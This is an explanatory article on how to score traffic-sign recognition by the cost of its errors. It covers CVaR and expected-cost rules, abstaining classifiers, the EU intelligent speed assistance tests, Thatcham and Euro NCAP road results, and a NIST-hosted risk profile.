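Minimising CVaR leads to much more cautious answers than minimising expected cost. If the sign is either a 40 or a 70, answering 70 has the lower CVaR only if the chance of a 40 is below 1%, compared with about 9% for expected cost. CVaR also stops rising once severe outcomes fill the worst 10%, so answering 70 has a CVaR of 10 whether the chance of a 40 is 10% or 60%.

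A more serious weakness is that step 2 keeps only the top label. If the network assigns 0.6 to "70" and 0.4 to "40" for every image, "70" is always the top label and answering 70 has a CVaR of zero. The expected cost is 4.0 for answering 70 and 0.6 for answering 40, so the expected-cost rule would answer 40. The method also misses consistent errors, because it detects only answers that change with noise. If a sticker makes the network misread a 40 as 70 in every image, the calculated risk is zero.

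### Waiting for a better view

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the ten types of sign in their cost table, simulating the approach to each sign in six intervals. By the end of the first interval, the image had a sixth of its final number of pixels and six times its final noise.

The car acts only when the lowest risk falls below a threshold. Liu and colleagues also use earlier readings by averaging the risks so far, with more weight on recent intervals. They compared thresholds of €1,000, €10,000 and €50,000 over 100 trials.

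Many of the errors in the cost table cost around €100,000. For an error of that size, the risk in a single interval is €10,000 if a different label ranks first 1% of the time. The €50,000 threshold corresponds to 5%, and the €1,000 threshold to 0.1%.

Averaging over intervals adds further delay. Suppose the risk is €100,000 in the first interval and zero afterwards, and each interval counts half as much as the next. The average falls to about €33,000 after two intervals, €6,700 after four and €1,600 after six. The car would act after two intervals with the loosest threshold and after four with the middle one. With the strictest, it wouldn't act before passing the sign. Liu and colleagues also found that looser thresholds led to earlier decisions.

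A late decision can be dangerous even if it is correct. By the Highway Code's braking distances, slowing from 70 to 40 mph takes about 51 metres. If a car doing 70 first detects a 40 sign three seconds before reaching it, it has 63 metres left after two of the six intervals but only 31 metres after four. Of the three thresholds in the example, only the loosest would let the car slow down in time. The cost table covers wrong answers but not waiting, so the calculated risk doesn't include this danger.

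When the images were poor, the lowest-risk answer was often "construction". Liu and colleagues explain that the car responds to this sign by driving slowly and cautiously, which is intuitively the safest action when it can't see well. If the rows of their cost table are the true signs, as the paper defines them, wrongly answering "construction" costs at most €121,000, the lowest maximum for any of the ten answers. With the rows and columns swapped, a different answer would have the lowest maximum, so the results are some evidence that the table, whose orientation was in doubt, is printed the right way round.

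Choosing the label with the lowest risk gave an *action accuracy* (the share of cases in which the car chose the correct action) nearly 20% better than choosing the most probable label. This comparison treated each interval separately, without averaging the risk over the approach.

Some of this gain may come from the preference for "construction". Construction signs and two other types require the same action. If the test had equal numbers of all ten types, and the other seven each required a different action, always classifying signs as "construction" would lead to the right action 30% of the time, compared with 16% for random guessing. On the poorest images, this constant answer could therefore gain 14 percentage points over guessing, even if the car couldn't recognize any signs.

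A comparison with the best constant answer would show how much of the gain came from reading the signs. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) recommends this comparison for every system. Liu and colleagues also don't report the average cost of the car's errors, although the method is meant to reduce costly errors.

### Errors that persist as the car approaches

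Liu and colleagues add fresh noise to each image, so their test leaves out problems that affect every image of a sign. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) studied such problems in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, using GTSRB's series of images of each sign. They simulated nine kinds of problem, such as rain, haze and a dirty lens, and kept most of them the same throughout a series.

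Their network misread 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. If the errors had been independent, a vote over ten images would have been wrong for fewer than one in 1,000 signs, instead of about one in 27.

A system that multiplies the error probabilities of successive images as if they were independent will greatly underestimate the chance of error. Groß and colleagues found that using the highest error probability in the series was too cautious. Their alternative is a decision tree that estimates the chance of error from factors such as how many readings agree. For 65.9% of cases, the tree gave an error probability of 0.72%, the lowest it could guarantee with 99.9% confidence. But this is the probability of any wrong label, and the expected-cost rule needs a separate probability for each possible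 wrong label.

### Declining to answer

The car's options don't have to match the list of signs. Ferrer gives the example of a doctor looking at a brain scan, who can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. A car could likewise decline to name the sign and use a map or alert the driver. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) traces classification with the option to decline to work by Chow in 1957, and treats declining as one more possible answer.

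Suppose declining to answer costs 2, and the other costs are those from the revised example, where 70 → 40 costs 5 and 70 → 30 costs 8. For the blurred image, the lowest expected cost of any label is 4.3, so the car should decline. For the clearer image, answering 70 has an expected cost of 1.2, so the car should answer.

If the sign is either a 40 or a 70, the car should answer 40 when the probability of 70 is below 40%, answer 70 when it is above 80%, and decline in between. These thresholds come from the costs, whereas Gharib and Bondavalli based their two proposed thresholds on a tolerable rate of hazards. If declining cost more than 3.33, the car should never decline, because one of the two labels would always have a lower expected cost.

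The cost of declining is hard to set because it depends on what the car does next. Checking a reliable map may cost almost nothing, while keeping to the previous speed limit could cost as much as misreading the sign. *MOBA* (2019) notes that minimising expected cost requires the costs of correct, wrong and withheld answers, which are often difficult to obtain. For problems with two classes, *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) instead has the user set a separate limit on each kind of error, and the classifier can decline to answer to meet both limits.

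In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues measured how much withholding doubtful answers helps. They tried several checks, including whether the input looked unlike the training data and whether the top probability was too low. They also added unfamiliar inputs to the tests, such as rotated photographs and types of network attack missing from the training data.

| Task and classifier | Wrong, without checks | Wrong, with checks | Withheld | Share of withheld answers that were wrong |
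|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air and oil leaks, XGBoost | 12.57% | 0.13% | 12.51% | 99% |
| Network attacks, random forest | 12.33% | 2.25% | 24.45% | 41% |
| Photographs, AlexNet | 40.77% | 13.9% | 52.4% | 51% |

AlexNet's errors fell by about two-thirds, but its correct answers also fell, from 59.23% of all images to 33.68%. A car with these results would need its backup for more than half the signs.

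The result for leaks, which looks almost perfect, comes from a task with only two possible answers. If 99% of the withheld answers were wrong, the system could have reversed them and been right on 99% of them, which means the check was acting as a better classifier than the one it was checking.

Relying on the top probability can be dangerous. The random forest gave nearly all of its wrong answers a probability of at least 0.8. When Zoppi and colleagues withheld only the answers below that threshold, they withheld 0.12% of all answers, and the error rate fell only from 12.33% to 12.31%.

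Zoppi and colleagues argue that reading traffic signs suits this approach, because a car can reject an uncertain reading as long as it recognises the sign soon enough afterwards. Their measures count all errors equally, so engineers applying them to speed limits would also need to know how many of the remaining errors were severe.

### Testing the answer the car acts on

Ferrer and colleagues recommend testing the decision stage together with the rest of the system. For a car that uses the expected-cost rule, the confusion matrix should count the rule's answers, with an extra column for signs where the rule gives no answer. If the car combines several images before acting, engineers should count one answer each time the car approaches a sign.

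Engineers should count correct actions as well as correct labels, because a car can still act correctly when it confuses two signs that call for the same action. It can also read a 40 speed limit sign correctly but too late to slow down. Action accuracy still treats all wrong actions as equally bad, so engineers also need the average cost and the number of severe errors.

Robustness tests need the same change. Suppose a little dirt on a 70 sign lowers the probability of "70" from 0.85 to 0.75 and raises that of "40" from 0.15 to 0.25. The most probable label is still "70", so an ordinary robustness test would show no change. But a car with thresholds of 40% and 80% would go from answering "70" to giving no answer.

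The results also apply to only one set of costs. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) points out that two classifiers can lead to the same decisions under one set of costs and different decisions under another. If developers save the network's probabilities for every test image, they can recalculate the results whenever the costs change, without running the network again.

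## What official tests of speed-sign reading measure

Regulators also have to turn safety aims into tests, and European Union law already does this for speed signs. New cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which determines the current speed limit and either warns drivers who exceed it or holds the car back. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the tests for these systems. According to the Council of the European Union (2021), ISA is mandatory from July 2022 for new vehicle types and from July 2024 for all new vehicles. ISA is meant to slow drivers down, because even a small reduction in speed helps to prevent accidents or make them less severe.

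### Three signs and a long drive

An ISA system may use a camera, a digital map or both. It has to determine the limit from every numerical speed-limit sign within two seconds of the car passing it, or within 10 metres if the car is going slower than 20 km/h. It also has to handle signs without a number. An annex lists what these signs mean in each country. For example, the sign at the entrance to a Belgian town means a limit of 50 km/h.

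These duties apply only when the sign is undamaged, uncovered and in clear view for at least a second, without blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain or snow. The legal requirement therefore excludes most of the changes that worry engineers in robustness tests, such as glare and dirt.

In the first test, the testers put up at least three different numerical signs that aren't in the car's map and drive the car past them. The car must display the right number for every sign in time. For the remaining numerical signs, the manufacturer can submit documents instead. If the testers use only three signs, a perfect result shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 63%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

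The main road test is a drive of 400 km on public roads. Urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways (with similar fast roads) must each make up at least a quarter of the distance, and at least 15% of it must be in the dark. The testers may stop after 300 km if the score has settled. They agree the route beforehand with the manufacturer and the approval authority. The score is

$$TP_D = \frac{d_{\text{correct}}}{d_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%$$

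where $d_{\text{correct}}$ is the distance over which the system had the correct limit. To pass, it needs at least 90% over the whole route and at least 80% on each type of road.

The testers leave out stretches where the sign was partly hidden, rotated, missing or ambiguous, but the manufacturer can ask them to count the correct readings there. Suppose a car has the right limit on 322 of 360 ordinary kilometres, so it scores 89.4% and fails. If it also had the right limit on 20 of the 40 excluded kilometres, and the testers accepted just those 20, its score would rise to 342/380, or exactly 90%.

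### Wrong by 10 or wrong by 50

Two hypothetical systems, T and U, drive the same 400 km. Both display the wrong limit on 20 km of town roads where the true limit is 50 km/h. T displays 60 there, and U displays 100.

| | T | U |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 100 km of urban roads | 80% | 80% |
| Correct on 150 km of non-urban roads | 100% | 100% |
| Correct on 150 km of motorway | 100% | 100% |
| Correct overall | 95% | 95% |
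| Limit displayed on the wrong 20 km | 60 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Result | Pass | Pass |

The formula has no term for the size of an error, so T and U get the same score. It has no term for direction either, so a third system that displayed 20 on the same roads would also get that score. The rule allows more error than this example contains. Urban roads can make up half of the route, and a system could then display 100 on 40 km of 50 km/h streets and still pass the drive.

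A driver doing 75 km/h in the town is 25% above the limit T displays and gets an audible or pedal warning after about four seconds, but gets no warning with U. If the systems control speed instead of giving warnings, T holds the car to about 60 km/h, while U allows 100 km/h, which gives the car four times the kinetic energy it would have at the true limit.

The regulation grades a driver's speeding by how far it exceeds the displayed limit, but it doesn't score the system's own mistakes by their size. For the usual kind of warning, a driver at least 30% over the displayed limit must be warned after three seconds, while one who is only just over may have to wait six.

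It would be easy to add one by calculating the risk score from kilometres instead of images. With a severity of 1 for T's error and 10 for U's, T scores 0.05 and U scores 0.5. A separate ceiling on the distance with a limit at least 20 km/h too high would also catch U, without needing severity numbers.

### Just after the limit changes

Scoring by distance also gives little weight to an error over a short stretch, even where the driver most needs the information. Suppose a car comes off a 100 km/h road into a village with a limit of 50, and the display changes 400 metres late. If the village is a kilometre long, the display is wrong for 40% of it but for only 0.1% of the test route.

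A system could be late at every change of limit and still pass the distance test, provided the late stretches aren't concentrated on one type of road. If the route has 100 changes and the system is 400 metres late each time (29 seconds at 50 km/h), it is wrong over 40 km, which is the permitted 10%.

Two other provisions might catch such a system. The two-second rule applies to every numerical sign in good condition, although the separate sign test may use only three of them. On the long drive, the testers must check that the system adopts each new limit at "a reasonable distance" before or after the change. The Commission gives no figure for this distance, so the result could depend on who is testing.

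### Thatcham's road tests

Thatcham Research, which is insurer-backed according to Autocar's *Thatcham ends 22-year Euro NCAP partnership*, compared the two ways of scoring on real cars in 2026. Its testers drove three models just over 4,500 miles and recorded whether each displayed the correct limit whenever the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for all three.

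| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three cars would reach the EU's 90% threshold when scored by distance, yet the MG was wrong at about one in four speed-limit changes. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports Thatcham's view that scoring by distance is a useful baseline but may not reflect performance at key moments. Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, so slightly late displays don't explain the gap.

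The MG was wrong at 25.7% of the changes but over only 8.7% of the distance. This may be because it often switched to the correct limit further down the road, or because most of its errors were on short stretches. If every wrong reading had lasted until the next change, the stretches it got wrong would have averaged only about 28% of the length of the ones it got right. Either way, its 91.3% accuracy by distance is a poor guide to how often a driver sees a wrong limit after passing a sign.

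Neither account gives the number of changes each car met, so it's hard to say how precise the percentages are. Chance would not easily explain the 16-point gap between the BMW and the MG, even if each car met only 200 independent changes. Three cars are too few to show how common the problem is, although Thatcham says their systems represent 10% of those in new cars.

Counting changes instead of kilometres still doesn't measure how severe the errors are. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's were much larger. He thinks a test should also measure how wrong a reading is.

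This could reverse the ranking. The Tesla was wrong at 17.4% of changes and the BMW at 9.7%, so the Tesla made about 1.8 times as many errors per change. If the average BMW error did more than 1.8 times as much harm as the average Tesla error, the BMW would be more harmful despite scoring better on both measures. Al-Ani doesn't give the average size of the BMW's errors or say how many were too high, so the published results aren't enough to determine which car is more harmful.

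All three cars also displayed limits that don't legally exist in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham warns that such a reading can cause harsh braking or acceleration if adaptive cruise control acts on it, and wants manufacturers to filter these readings out. Filtering is an easy way to remove some severe errors, but it wouldn't stop a car reading 40 as 70, because 70 is a legal limit.

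Al-Ani suggests a pass mark of at least 90% at changes of limit, which only the BMW would have reached. The Commission's 2020 draft included a similar requirement based on passing signs, as well as one based on distance. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wanted the sign-based requirement set at 99% for numerical signs and 95% for other signs and conditional limits, and the distance-based requirement raised from 90% to 95%. The final regulation requires 90% by distance and sets no percentage for signs.

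### Euro NCAP's second score

Euro NCAP, an independent organisation that gives new cars safety ratings, now uses both kinds of score. Its earlier method didn't separate the best and worst cars in Thatcham's test. It grouped the BMW i5 with the 5 Series, and rated the speed assistance of both the 5 Series and the MG ZS as "adequate".

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires testers to drive at least 2,000 km through three to five countries. They record an event whenever the true limit or the displayed limit changes, so a system also loses marks if its display switches to a wrong number between signs. A change on the display is valid only if it occurs within two seconds before or after the real change.

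A car earns two points for being correct over more than 80% of the distance and two more if the share of events it gets right passes a second threshold. Euro NCAP prints that threshold as "> 80 -10%", which presumably means 70%. Euro NCAP's draft *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2024) set it at 80%. If Thatcham's events were the same as Euro NCAP's, the MG's 74.3% would pass at 70% but fail at 80%.

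The event score matters more here than it would in the EU test because urban roads make up only 5% to 10% of the route in each country and have no separate pass mark. A car that displayed the wrong limit in every town could still be correct over 90% of the distance. It would probably score worse on events, since limits tend to change more often in towns.

Neither score depends on how far the displayed limit was from the true one, though the testers collect the data needed to calculate this. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* describes one camera filming the displayed limit and another filming the road ahead, with map data and precise positioning as a check. Euro NCAP could use these recordings to fill in a confusion matrix of true and displayed limits and apply a severity matrix to it, without any more test drives.

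### The driver as the backup

In the recitals that explain the regulation, the European Commission notes that signs can be missing, vandalised or badly placed, so it treats ISA as a "best-effort driver assistance system" and the driver as always responsible for obeying the rules. It doesn't expect ISA to interpret limits better than an average driver. Thatcham accepts that drivers are legally responsible, and Al-Ani said in Fleet World's *New government under pressure to adopt vehicle safety regulations* that wrong information from ISA doesn't excuse speeding.

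This is a fair answer for a car that only displays the limit to an attentive driver. A large error might even be less dangerous than a small one, because the driver is more likely to notice that 100 is wrong on a town street than that 60 is. ISA systems that control speed also have some protection. The driver can override them by pressing the accelerator harder, and they are not allowed to slow the car by more than 3 m/s².

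Legal responsibility is a weaker answer to misread signs when the car acts on the reading before the driver has noticed the mistake, because assigning blame for speeding doesn't slow the car down. Euro NCAP gives up to eight points for cruise control that takes its speed from the detected limit, twice as many as for detecting limits accurately. When the detected limit rises, this cruise control has to speed the car up if traffic allows, and the manufacturer may let it do so without asking the driver first.

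Relying on the driver also means the driver has to leave the system on. The law requires ISA to switch back on at every start, but drivers can turn it off for the journey. Thatcham's main concern is that wrong readings lead them to do so. ETSC cites data on more than 100,000 users of a TomTom navigation app in 2020. Of these, 79% had turned on its audible speed warning, but 30% of that group had turned it off again. ETSC had no data on their reasons but suspects that the warning annoyed them.

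Readings that are too low are likely to be especially annoying. If a car displays 30 mph on a 40 mph road, a driver doing exactly 40 is 33% over the displayed limit and gets the fastest warning. A severity matrix would normally give this error a low rating. But if many such errors persuade people to switch ISA off, they lose its protection when they are speeding. Engineers would miss this harm if they rated each confusion on its own, because it comes from the errors' combined effect.

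### A risk profile with one row for misread signs

Similar questions arise for cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) applies the AI Risk Management Framework to such cars. The framework is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST hosts the profile on its website, but the profile is labelled "Version 0.0" and its text describes it as a thesis, so it shouldn't be mistaken for an official standard.

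Carlton and Eshete rate likelihood from 1 to 4 and impact from 1 to 3, and add the two to get a risk score. These are five of their 23 risks.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tree or other object hides a sign | 3 | 3 | 6 (critical) |
| The system doesn't recognise a school bus's stop sign | 2 | 3 | 5 (high) |
| The system identifies the wrong type of sign | 1 | 3 | 4 (moderate) |
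| Staff aren't proficient at their jobs | 2 | 2 | 4 (moderate) |
| The system can't easily switch between mph and km/h | 1 | 2 | 3 (low) |

The third row has to cover nearly every confusion between signs. Its examples are stop signs and wrong-way signs, so it isn't clear whether it includes a 40 read as a 70, where the system gets the type of sign right and only the number wrong. Another row, which also scores 4, covers signs that the system misclassifies because of vandalism, weather or age. Neither row separates dangerous misreadings from harmless ones.

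The low score for mixing up units is hard to justify. A car that mistakes a 50 km/h limit for 50 mph drives at 80 km/h, with about 2.6 times the kinetic energy, and would repeat the mistake at every sign until someone corrected it. The impact scale is part of the problem because it combines how many people a failure affects with how badly it could hurt them. A "moderate" failure affects several users but not all, while a "major" one affects the whole system and could cause a fatal accident, so a misreading that kills one pedestrian doesn't clearly fit either category.

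Adding likelihood to impact seems to conflict with the usual definition of risk as probability times severity. The sum would be justified if each step on both scales stood for the same multiple, such as ten times as likely or ten times as harmful, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Carlton and Eshete don't define their levels this way, so a difference of one point has no fixed meaning.

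They also write that people will trust these systems if they detect signs "at a rate better than human drivers". Comparing detection rates would also treat all errors as equal.

A carmaker could improve the profile by splitting the row for misread signs. Reading 40 as 30 might be "possible" with a minor impact, which scores 3, and reading 40 as 70 might be "unlikely" with a major impact, which scores 4. Both would still fall below 5, the score at which Carlton and Eshete ask for a response plan.
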